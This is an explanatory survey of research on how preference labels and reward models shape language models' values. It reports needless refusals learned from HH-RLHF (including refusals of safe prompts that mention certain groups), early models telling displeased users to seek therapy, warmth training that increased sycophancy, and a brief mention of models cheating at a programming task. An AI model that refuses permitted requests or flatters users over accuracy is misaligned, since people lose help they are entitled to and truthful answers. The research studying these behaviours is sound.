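Even a category that people apply consistently may not measure what its name suggests. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) studied plans for answering maths and trivia questions. People's preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped users, whether the researchers measured help by accuracy, speed or both. Reward models often agreed with each other more than 80% of the time about which plan was more helpful, probably because they had learned from similar data.

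### What "harmless" came to mean

Chehbouni and colleagues audited HH-RLHF, which researchers had by then used to train more than 200 models. They sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten groups, including theft, violence, privacy and racist language. One group contained prompts unrelated to harm, such as a question about whether time flows only forwards. The dataset doesn't record severity, so a prompt about alphabet soup counts as much in training as one about a violent crime.

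They then read about 4,200 conversations, a tenth of those whose final response the dataset marks as the more harmless one.

| Type of response | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Gave what the user asked for, or expressed harmful opinions about minorities |

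The harmful responses were chosen only because the alternatives were worse. Each conversation had only one reader, who was a member of the research team, so another team would get somewhat different figures. But a second reader probably wouldn't turn 12% into a majority.

To find out what models learn from this, the team used SFT followed by DPO to train three small, older models without extensive safety training. They used three versions of the data: the helpful portion alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset without prompts that mention any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to reveal needless refusals. Each cell gives the refusal rate for safe prompts, then for unsafe ones.

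| Model | Helpful portion only | Full dataset | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1%, 0.1% | 33.7%, 61.2% | 23.2%, 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1%, 1.4% | 16.0%, 44.2% | 17.2%, 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1%, 1.0% | 26.0%, 62.5% | 21.4%, 59.3% |

The harmless portion taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, but also many safe ones. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts about discrimination that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless portion, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful one. If a model uses the subject of a prompt to choose between helping and refusing, it will treat the mention of some groups as a sign of danger.

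Removing the identity terms reduced needless refusals in two of the three models. It also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three, so some of the change may come from having fewer red-teaming examples. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry", which a model may also use when it doesn't understand a prompt. Many winning responses in the data were failures of that kind, so the refusal rates probably include failures to understand as well as cautious refusals.

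Bai and colleagues had run into a version of this problem. Some of their early models told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. A model can score well on harmlessness by saying little more than that it can't answer, which is easier to learn than being helpful. Because the workers always continued the conversation from the more harmful response, the data had few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. The researchers recommended that others ask workers to choose the best response instead.

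### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators on only about 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Collecting more votes or dropping unreliable annotators can fix this low agreement only if each vote expresses a real opinion about the category. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many votes don't express one.

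Some annotators rate the same or nearly the same thing more than once, and their ratings can differ widely. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, annotators' two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

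The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, so these inconsistencies weren't just random errors that would mostly cancel out in a large enough group. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Which prompts counted as harmful therefore depended on whose votes the researchers kept, even though the definition of "harmful" hadn't changed.

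The scale could explain part of the link between consistency and severity, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The annotators were also rating single prompts, which may be harder to do consistently than choosing between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train reward models on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether doing so would help.

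A test of whether each annotator is consistent can't detect annotators who apply different definitions. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another may always take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both would pass the test.

Clearer instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement. For example, Wang and colleagues clarified whether "coherence" covers earlier turns in a conversation. With that and other quality checks, agreement on coherence rose from 0.17 to 0.39. But they also removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, and excluded about half of all annotations. This removes careless annotators, along with any who carefully applied a less common reading of the word.

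A model judge can apply one reading of each category across a large dataset, but its labels aren't necessarily reliable. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with individual people about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 33% because ties were allowed. The people agreed with each other slightly less often. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed pairs from UltraFeedback and other datasets when a separate reward model disagreed with the label, and models trained on the remaining pairs did better on almost all benchmarks. So noisy labels do some damage, at least to general ability.

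### Separate scores

One response to these problems is to keep the categories apart for longer. HelpSteer2's reward model produces five scores for each response. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict verbosity separately is less likely to mistake length for quality. To rank responses on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, they combined the scores of their 70-billion-weight model as

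$$0.65\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.8\,\text{correctness} + 0.45\,\text{coherence} + 0.55\,\text{complexity} - 0.4\,\text{verbosity}$$

They searched for the weights that worked best on the test, so how much each category counts depends partly on the test. Anyone who has to pick one response still needs a single ranking. But separate scores let a developer change the weights later without collecting new labels.

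Some evidence suggests that scoring aspects of a response separately produces better models, but it is not conclusive. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of GPT-4's scores for four aspects and another on a single overall score. The first predicted human preferences correctly 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%, with most of the gap coming from one of four test sets. The gap could also be due to how GPT-4 scored the responses, since it saw four side by side when it scored the aspects but only one at a time when it gave overall scores.

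*PKU-SafeRLHF* reports that separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness significantly improved safety compared with a single preference. However, the two versions used different training methods, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the labels.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proposes training one network to predict both an overall preference and separate attribute scores. Its analysis assumes that the attribute scores tend to rise with the overall preference. This assumption fits HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness much better than HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness.

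### Labels that record whose values they express

Scoring attributes separately doesn't help if people disagree about what they want. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark of how well responses suit particular users, used a reward model to estimate HelpSteer2's five attributes for each response. None of the attributes correlated much with people's choices of which response better suited the user.

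In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group labels by the value behind them. HH-RLHF doesn't record why anyone preferred a response, so they used value classes that another team had assigned to its pairs. Their model learns a vector for each class and adds it to the representation of the text, so the same response can get different scores under different values.

On HH-RLHF, the new model was 64% accurate, compared with 61% for the ordinary model. The larger benefit was in calibration. A model is well calibrated if the responses it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. The ordinary model's calibration varied a lot between value classes, while the new model's was close to ideal in nearly all of them. But a developer has to tell the model which value class applies, and researchers drew up the list of classes.

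### Detailed rubrics

A rubric replaces a broad heading such as "helpful" with a list of specific criteria. Much of the recent work on rubrics uses language models as judges and examines whether they can apply each criterion consistently and separately from the others.

More detailed criteria seem to make model judges more consistent, though a judge can also apply a bad criterion consistently. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that model judges' scores for a set of conversations varied much less when the prompt described the criteria in detail. On HelpSteer2, the judges were fairly reliable for helpfulness and complexity (0.66 to 0.89) but less so for coherence (0.40 to 0.68), which people also found hard to agree on.

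The halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score, makes it harder to keep criteria separate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges consider one criterion at a time in its main experiments, as earlier research recommends.

Model judges may be better than people at scoring each criterion separately. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in essay scores, as the correlation that remains between different criteria after allowing for an essay's overall quality. When models and people scored the same essays on the same criteria, the models showed a weaker halo. On one set, the median for the models was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. A first comparison had found a stronger halo in the models, with an average of 0.26 against 0.15 for people, but the models and people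 had scored different essays on different criteria.

Model judges and human experts don't necessarily distinguish between the same criteria. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two model judges with experts who had rated summaries on four criteria. The experts' criteria fell into two groups, and scores within each group tended to rise and fall together. Both models separated the criteria about as much as the experts did overall, but grouped them differently. A developer who replaced the experts with either model would therefore be training on a different set of distinctions, even if the four criteria kept the same names and definitions.

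## Do preference labels create value concepts or select among those already learned?

An image classifier trained from scratch starts with random weights, so everything it learns about beagles comes from its training photographs and their labels. A reward model starts as a language model already trained on text that included novels, court judgments, advice columns and arguments about when a lie is acceptable. It may therefore be able to tell an honest answer from an evasive one before it is trained on any preference pairs.

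The labels add little information by comparison. The labels on 100,000 preference pairs carry at most 100,000 bits, about what a computer needs to store 2,000 words of plain text. That may be too little to teach a model what honesty is but enough to set how much weight the model gives it.

Preference training could change the priority a model gives a value or the model's concept of that value. Priority is the weight the value gets when it competes with something else, such as kindness or brevity. People who agree on which answers are honest can still disagree about whether to lie to spare a friend's feelings. The concept determines which cases the value covers. For example, two people who both put honesty first can disagree about whether a true but misleading answer is dishonest.

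### Selecting and creating, in terms of the loss

The last layer of a reward model multiplies the final internal state $h$ by a vector of weights $w$, so the score is $r = w \cdot h$. With the Bradley-Terry loss, each training step changes $w$ in proportion to

$$(1-P)\,(h_c - h_r)$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the states for the chosen and rejected responses, and $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice.

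Suppose one number in $h$ tracks how honest a response is and another tracks its length. If the chosen response is 2 units more honest and equally long, the step adds weight only to honesty. If the two responses are equally honest and the chosen one is 3 units longer, the step adds weight only to length. In both cases, the step changes the weight on a distinction that the pretrained network already made, so the labels have selected a concept. If $h$ were the same for honest and evasive responses, no choice of $w$ could separate them. Training would have to change the earlier layers until $h$ differed between them, and the labels would then have helped create a concept. Developers usually let training adjust the earlier layers too, so both can happen at once.

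### Love and freedom

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined what reward models favour by having them score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 answers, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 each scored about 256,000.

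Ten public reward models ranked answers very differently, even when the same developer had made them. One Gemma-based model gave some of its highest scores to "love", "felicity" and "wonder", and some of its lowest to "blacks", "killers" and "massacres". The researchers suspect that harmlessness training may have lowered the scores of words for groups of people. This would fit the audit of HH-RLHF, in which some groups' names were more common in the harmless portion. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether a bias came from the preference data or from the underlying language model.

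*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much the same team, tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of preference data. It started with two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variations of "Freedom".

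To find out whether this was part of a pattern, the researchers used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency and communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "family" and "friends", concern relationships. They had ten leading reward models rank these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

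When ranking words for the best thing, Llama-based models placed agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models placed communion words higher. The effect was medium-sized. In both groups, communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

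The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, whereas a model to which agency words were merely more familiar would rank them higher for both questions. A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less convincing results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did on both questions, so that difference may have little to do with values.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models themselves when they looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B give to these words as answers. It appeared in the chat versions and also in the purely pretrained ones.

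They also borrowed an idea from DPO, which treats the log-ratio between a trained model and its starting model as a score. They applied it to two models from different companies, as if someone had trained Gemma until it became Llama, and weighted the result by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. The weighting gives almost no weight to tokens that neither model would produce. For instance, if $p$ is $10^{-12}$ and $q$ is $10^{-9}$, the log-ratio is 6.9, but the weighted score is only about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. Of the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap mostly grew with model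 size.

### The same preferences on different starting models

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. They used about 77,000 preference pairs from one collection, or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another, and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps.

On the first collection, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four copies. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy". The preference data clearly moved both models towards a common ranking, but the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, before the gap closed.

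More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, and the choice of collection mattered little. Offsetting the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. The same amount wasn't enough for a third starting model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. On the first collection, its gap with the others seemed to widen slightly during training. The researchers also found a large gap between two public reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities, so it may have preserved the bias too.

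These experiments show that preference training acts on priorities the model already has, but they leave some doubt about how hard those priorities are to change. Preference datasets mostly compare whole answers to practical requests, and few of their pairs concern whether love is greater than freedom. Where no pairs address a question, the loss doesn't push the model to change, and its pretrained habits remain. A few hundred pairs that directly compared agency with communion might have closed the gap.

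The training method may also have limited how much the reward models changed. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Their reward models also started from chat versions of Llama and Gemma, which Meta and Google had already fine-tuned after pretraining. Some of the inherited difference could therefore come from that fine-tuning. But models that had only been pretrained showed a matching split, which is the best reason to think that most of the difference comes from pretraining.

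### When do a model's stances change?

Bhatia and colleagues used their 550 stance questions to follow language models through SFT and then preference training. They measured drift as the change in the probability of a supportive, neutral or opposing answer between the start and end of a stage.

The researchers first fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on one of two SFT datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by a language model. Neither dataset was designed to teach political views, but both did. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models had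 picked up the balance of their data, since 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

The researchers then trained these models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and SimPO. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. SimPO resembles DPO, but does not use the starting model as a reference and only requires the chosen response to beat the rejected one by a fixed margin. Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting drift as minimal, which is a little generous. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of support by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, though most of the other changes were around 0.1 or less.

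They suspected the data were the reason. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected responses usually took similar stances and differed in style, tone or length. So $h_c - h_r$ in the formula above was close to zero in any direction that tracks stance, and the labels gave the model almost no information about stance.

To test this, they took 9,453 prompts and had a large Qwen model write two responses to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then made two versions of the dataset, marking the supportive response as preferred in every pair of one version and the opposing response in every pair of the other. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive answer on immigration.

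| Method | UltraFeedback | New pairs, supportive response wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

With DPO, the new pairs changed the model's stance substantially. When the pairs favored the opposing response instead, DPO moved the model only part of the way, because SFT had left opposing answers with a low probability. PPO and SimPO moved the model no further than they had on UltraFeedback. The comparison is rough, since the two columns may not come from the same starting model, but it suggests that a clear difference in values between the responses is not enough by itself. The researchers attribute PPO's result to its penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they found larger drifts when they weakened the penalty. They think SimPO stops early because its loss changes the model little once the chosen response scores above the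 rejected one by the target margin.

SFT also seems important in much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only pretraining and SFT. The two behaved very similarly on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, needless refusals and cheating at a programming task. The team cautions that this may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

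Preference labels can still affect a model that never trains on them, because SFT data can carry their effects from one model to another. The answers in WildChat came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. If ChatGPT learned from those preferences to stay neutral on immigration, a Llama model that imitates its answers learns to stay neutral too.

### Priorities and boundaries

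A ranking of "Freedom" above "Love" shows which word a reward model favours, but not which acts the model would count as loving. Similarly, a model could rank honesty first and still treat every confident answer as honest. A supportive answer about immigration shows a stance on a policy, and people can reach the same stance from quite different values. Both studies therefore measure priorities and give only indirect evidence about concepts.

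Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models keep different kinds of "good" apart. They wrote 68 sentences that varied independently in how moral the act was and how grammatical the sentence was. People's ratings of the two qualities had a correlation of only 0.05, while those of several open-weight models had correlations between 0.33 and 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Closed models such as those from OpenAI didn't make this mistake, but for some of them, the morality of the act affected their estimates of what an object in the scene was worth.

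Moral judgement mostly distorted the other ratings, rather than the reverse. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97) and hardly depended on grammar. When the researchers reversed the moral direction in the models' activations, the grammar and price ratings became more accurate. So a model can agree with people about which acts are wrong and still apply that judgement where it doesn't belong. A test of priorities would miss this, because nobody had asked the model to choose between morality and grammar. But Cho and colleagues tested finished models, so they can't tell whether the confusion arose during pretraining or later.

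### Moral concepts before preference training

If preference labels mostly select among concepts a model has already learned, probes should find value concepts in models that have never trained on preference data. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for them in purely pretrained models. The categories came from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to distinguish sentences about it from similar neutral sentences.

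The network represented the six moral concerns as distinct but related. The cosine between pairs of probes averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. If the network had only a general detector for moral content, all six probes would point in the same direction, and the cosines would be close to 1. This arrangement of distinct but related concerns appeared early in pretraining, before the probes reached their full accuracy.

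The experiment used only 32 pairs of training sentences per concern, all written by another language model. The probes' categories also came from the theory, so the results don't show that a network would divide morality this way if nobody had supplied the list. The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one cluster and the other three concerns form another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this, though a test with six concerns is too weak to rule it out.

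In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven pretrained models with their chat versions. For five of the concerns, they averaged a model's activations on short scenarios and subtracted its average on a contrasting set. The resulting direction picked out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concern in all 35 combinations of pretrained model and concern, though sometimes only weakly. The lowest AUC was a little above 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5.

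Post-training (all training after pretraining) changed these directions differently in each model family. It made care much easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity easier to separate in Mistral 7B, but made all five concerns harder to separate in Qwen2.5 7B. It barely affected Llama 3.1 70B.

When Yu and colleagues added one of these directions to a model's activations, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. After post-training, adding the same relative amount had over three times as much effect as before in Llama 3.1 8B, but only a quarter to a half as much in the Qwen models. Post-training seems to have kept the concepts but changed how strongly they influence the answers, which is close to a change of priority.

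Two other papers also suggest that preference labels select among value concepts already learned. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes an internal direction that tracks how well a model represents things as going. The researchers used DPO to train 50 models, each to pick one particular word over random alternatives. The chosen word moved up this existing direction, even in ordinary sentences, although the loss did not include the direction. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen and OLMo models place 66 values in similar relations to one another, with an average correlation of 0.84. This similarity would be expected if the arrangement comes from the kind of text that all these models train on.

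### What post-training seems to add

Refusal is the most likely case of post-training creating a new concept. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two directions in pretrained and post-trained models. The first separates true statements from false ones, such as claims about which country a city is in. It stayed nearly the same after post-training, and researchers could use the pretrained model's version to influence the post-trained model. The second separates harmful requests, which a chat model refuses, from harmless ones. It changed substantially, and the pretrained model's version had little effect on the post-trained model.

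The later refusal direction did work when the researchers transferred it back into the pretrained model. The pretrained model could evidently already refuse, so part of what post-training added may have been a link between certain requests and refusal. The stable truth direction is also limited evidence about honesty, because a model can represent that a statement is false and still assert it, and honesty as a value concerns what the model does with that information.

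In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for new concepts without choosing them in advance. They used a crosscoder, a small network that breaks down the activations of two models into a shared list of features. Each feature has one direction for the pretrained model and one for the chat model. If the pretrained model's direction shrinks to zero, the feature may be new to the chat model.

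Earlier researchers had found many features that seemed to exist only in chat models, but Minder and colleagues showed that most were side effects of the crosscoder's training loss. With a better loss, they still found some that appeared only in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Some of these responded to users stating false information, and others to questions about the model's own feelings. Several concerned refusal and distinguished between narrow types of harmful request. One responded strongly to a user who said they disliked French people, but not at all to a question about building a bomb.

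These features also affected the output. The researchers added features to the pretrained model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal predictions. Over the first few tokens of a response, adding the half of the features most specific to the chat model reduced the difference by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%.

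This is the best evidence that post-training forms concepts as well as selecting them. It fits the kinds of judgments the labels record, since ordinary text contains plenty of discussion of cruelty and lies, but few writers have to decide which requests a chatbot should refuse. Even so, Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

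It's also unclear how much of the change came from preference labels. The chat versions in these comparisons had been through SFT too, and Du and colleagues found that refusal directions differed among a pretrained Llama model, an SFT-only version and the final chat model. A cleaner test would train copies of one SFT model on preference pairs from annotators who define "honest" differently, then compare the copies on true but misleading answers that appeared in neither dataset. The labels would have changed the priority of honesty if the copies disagreed only about how much it matters, and the boundary of the concept if they disagreed about which of those answers are honest.

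## Does training on one named value change only that value?

A developer who wants a more honest chatbot can train it on preference pairs in which the more honest response wins. But honest responses usually differ from evasive ones in other ways, and training adds weight to those differences too. If the winning responses are on average 2 units more honest and 1 unit blunter, every step that adds weight to honesty adds half as much to bluntness, even though nobody labeled the responses for bluntness.

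The overlap can also be in the model rather than the data. If a model learned in pretraining that honest people tend to be blunt, its internal directions for honesty and bluntness may point partly the same way. Training that strengthens honesty will then also strengthen bluntness, even if the two responses in each training pair are equally blunt.

Several teams measured such side effects in 2026 by training models on one value and testing them on others.

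### Fifteen values from four datasets

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, pooled HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF and sorted the response pairs under 15 new headings, including "empathy", "honesty", "deception" and "violence". A Mistral model listed the values it found in each response. A pair went into the honesty set if the model listed honesty for exactly one of its two responses, and that response became the preferred one even if the original annotators had rejected it. This reversed the original preference in 17,197 of the 31,483 honesty pairs, more than half.

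To test whether people would recognise the values, the researchers showed 100 winning responses from each set to annotators, three per response. The annotators saw the intended value alongside three others and could tick any or none. At least one of the three ticked the intended value for 99% of the violence responses, 97% of the deception responses and 84% of the honesty responses, but for only 54% of the curiosity responses and 38% of the empathy responses. The average was about 77%. For 46% of the examples, the annotators disagreed about whether any of the values was present.

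Arora and colleagues think empathy did badly because most chatbot answers already show polite concern for the user, so people tick "empathy" only when an answer goes well beyond that, whereas violence stands out. Empathy was also the largest set, with 66,509 pairs. A model trained on it learns whatever the Mistral model labeled as empathy, which often isn't what people would call empathy.

The researchers used DPO to train eight models on each set. These were pretrained, SFT and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 13B, and pretrained and chat versions of Mistral Nemo 12B. They also tried simply prompting each model to express the value. The models then wrote texts on 212 political topics, and the Mistral model listed the values in each text. The table gives the share of texts that expressed the intended value, averaged over all 15 values, for three of the models.

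| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretrained | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| OLMo 2, chat version | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral Nemo, chat version | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

In the chat models, training on thousands of pairs had very little effect by itself, while naming the value in the prompt had a large effect. Arora and colleagues report their main side effects for training and prompting combined. In chat models, these side effects may therefore come mostly from the prompt, through what the model already associates with a word like "justice", and less from how the researchers divided the pairs.

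Related values often appeared together. Models trained and prompted for creativity often expressed innovation, those for justice often expressed fairness, and those for honesty often expressed respect and transparency. Some values also appeared with near-opposites. Pretrained models trained and prompted for deception expressed accuracy almost as prominently as deception. In the chat models, transparency and accountability ranked highest, and deception wasn't in the top five. The researchers attributed this to earlier safety training. However, these lists rank values by how often they appeared after training, without subtracting how often they appeared before it. "Understanding" or "empathy" is on nearly every list, so some of these values were probably already common.

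The results on human-like language are easier to interpret because they compare each model with its original version. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the models' answers for 14 behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or a personal history. Expressions of empathy and validation of the user increased for all 15 values. A Mistral model trained on humour also claimed to have a physical body. The increase in empathy and validation can't depend much on how any particular value relates to empathy, because it occurred with all 15. It looks more like a general result of this kind of training and prompting.

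The effects on safety partly matched the values' names. On 500 harmful instructions, models trained on honesty, empathy or legality refused more often than before training, and those trained on violence or deception refused less often. But training on creativity lowered refusals even more than training on violence did.

### Warmth and factual errors

Arora and colleagues conclude that value training makes models more sycophantic. But their benchmark counts a response as validating if it treats the user's feelings and opinions as legitimate. A model can do that without agreeing to anything false, so factual questions are a stricter test of sycophancy.

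In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations so that they sounded warmer but kept the same meaning and facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

The warm models made more errors than the originals on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the warm models' rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points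 higher than the originals'.

Warmth training didn't reduce the models' general capabilities. Their scores on a broad multiple-choice test and on school mathematics stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the multiple-choice test. They refused harmful requests as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

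Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't lower accuracy in every style. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) objects that the drop may still come from a shift in the training data, and calls for a control that trains on the same data with no added tone. The cold models partly answer this objection, since any shift caused by the conversations themselves would have affected them too. But if fine-tuning on old chatbot responses lowers accuracy by 5 points and a cold, direct style raises it by 5, the cold models would look unharmed even though some of the drop attributed to warmth came from the data. The neutral control would show whether this happened.

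If the effect is real, it probably comes from associations that the models already had. The researchers told GPT-4o to change only the style of the training responses, and they checked 50 of the results, so the responses should have been no less accurate than the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so warmth and evasion go together in the text that models learn from. They also suggest that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier preference training.

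Arora and colleagues found almost no loss on question answering, even for empathy, and contrast this with Ibrahim and colleagues' results. The two studies disagree less than this contrast suggests, because both found little change on broad knowledge and mathematics tests. Ibrahim and colleagues saw the damage in free-text answers, especially when users were upset or mistaken, and Arora and colleagues didn't test those conditions.

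Developers can reduce sycophancy while keeping much of a model's warmth, at least by prompting. *FIGS* (2026) tested four recent models with instructions to hold a position under pressure while staying warm and acknowledging what the user had disclosed. Sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra, and the models almost always acknowledged the user's feelings. Some conflict between warmth and avoiding sycophancy remained. Instructions to be purely factual lowered sycophancy by another 5 to 18 points, but the models then failed to give appropriate validation in 8% to 42% of cases.

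### Forty-nine values, one at a time

Liu and colleagues, whose comparison of value representations appears in the previous section, made the most systematic study of side effects. They started from 211 principles in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. They kept those that a model could follow or violate in a single reply, removed duplicates, and wrote a description of 10 to 25 words for each. This left 66 values, most of them narrower than "honesty" or "care". Two examples are avoiding moralising that the user didn't ask for and giving honest feedback on creative work. Values about extreme risks to humanity dropped out because models refused to write examples that violated them.

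For DPO, the researchers had Qwen3.6 27B judge which response, if either, fitted each value better in about 335,000 pairs from six public preference datasets. For 82% of the pairs, the choice was relevant to at least one of the 66 values, although the people who built most of these datasets had used quite different headings. The researchers assigned each pair to only one value, so no two values shared a training example. There were enough pairs to give 49 values 4,000 each. The two responses in an honesty pair could still differ in tact or length, and training would teach the model those differences too.

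For SFT, Qwen3.6 27B wrote 5,000 responses for each of the 49 values, under instructions to put that value above everything else. The team trained four starting models with each method: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion weights, and Qwen 3 with 8 and 30 billion. This produced 392 models.

They tested each model on 11,188 situations in which two of the 66 values call for different actions. In one, a gardener wants a definite yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost, and one possible action is to give a confident recommendation and tell the gardener not to bother asking local experts. A language model scored how well each response followed each value, and the average was the tested model's adherence to that value, from 0 to 1.

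If adherence to some value is $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, the side effect is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

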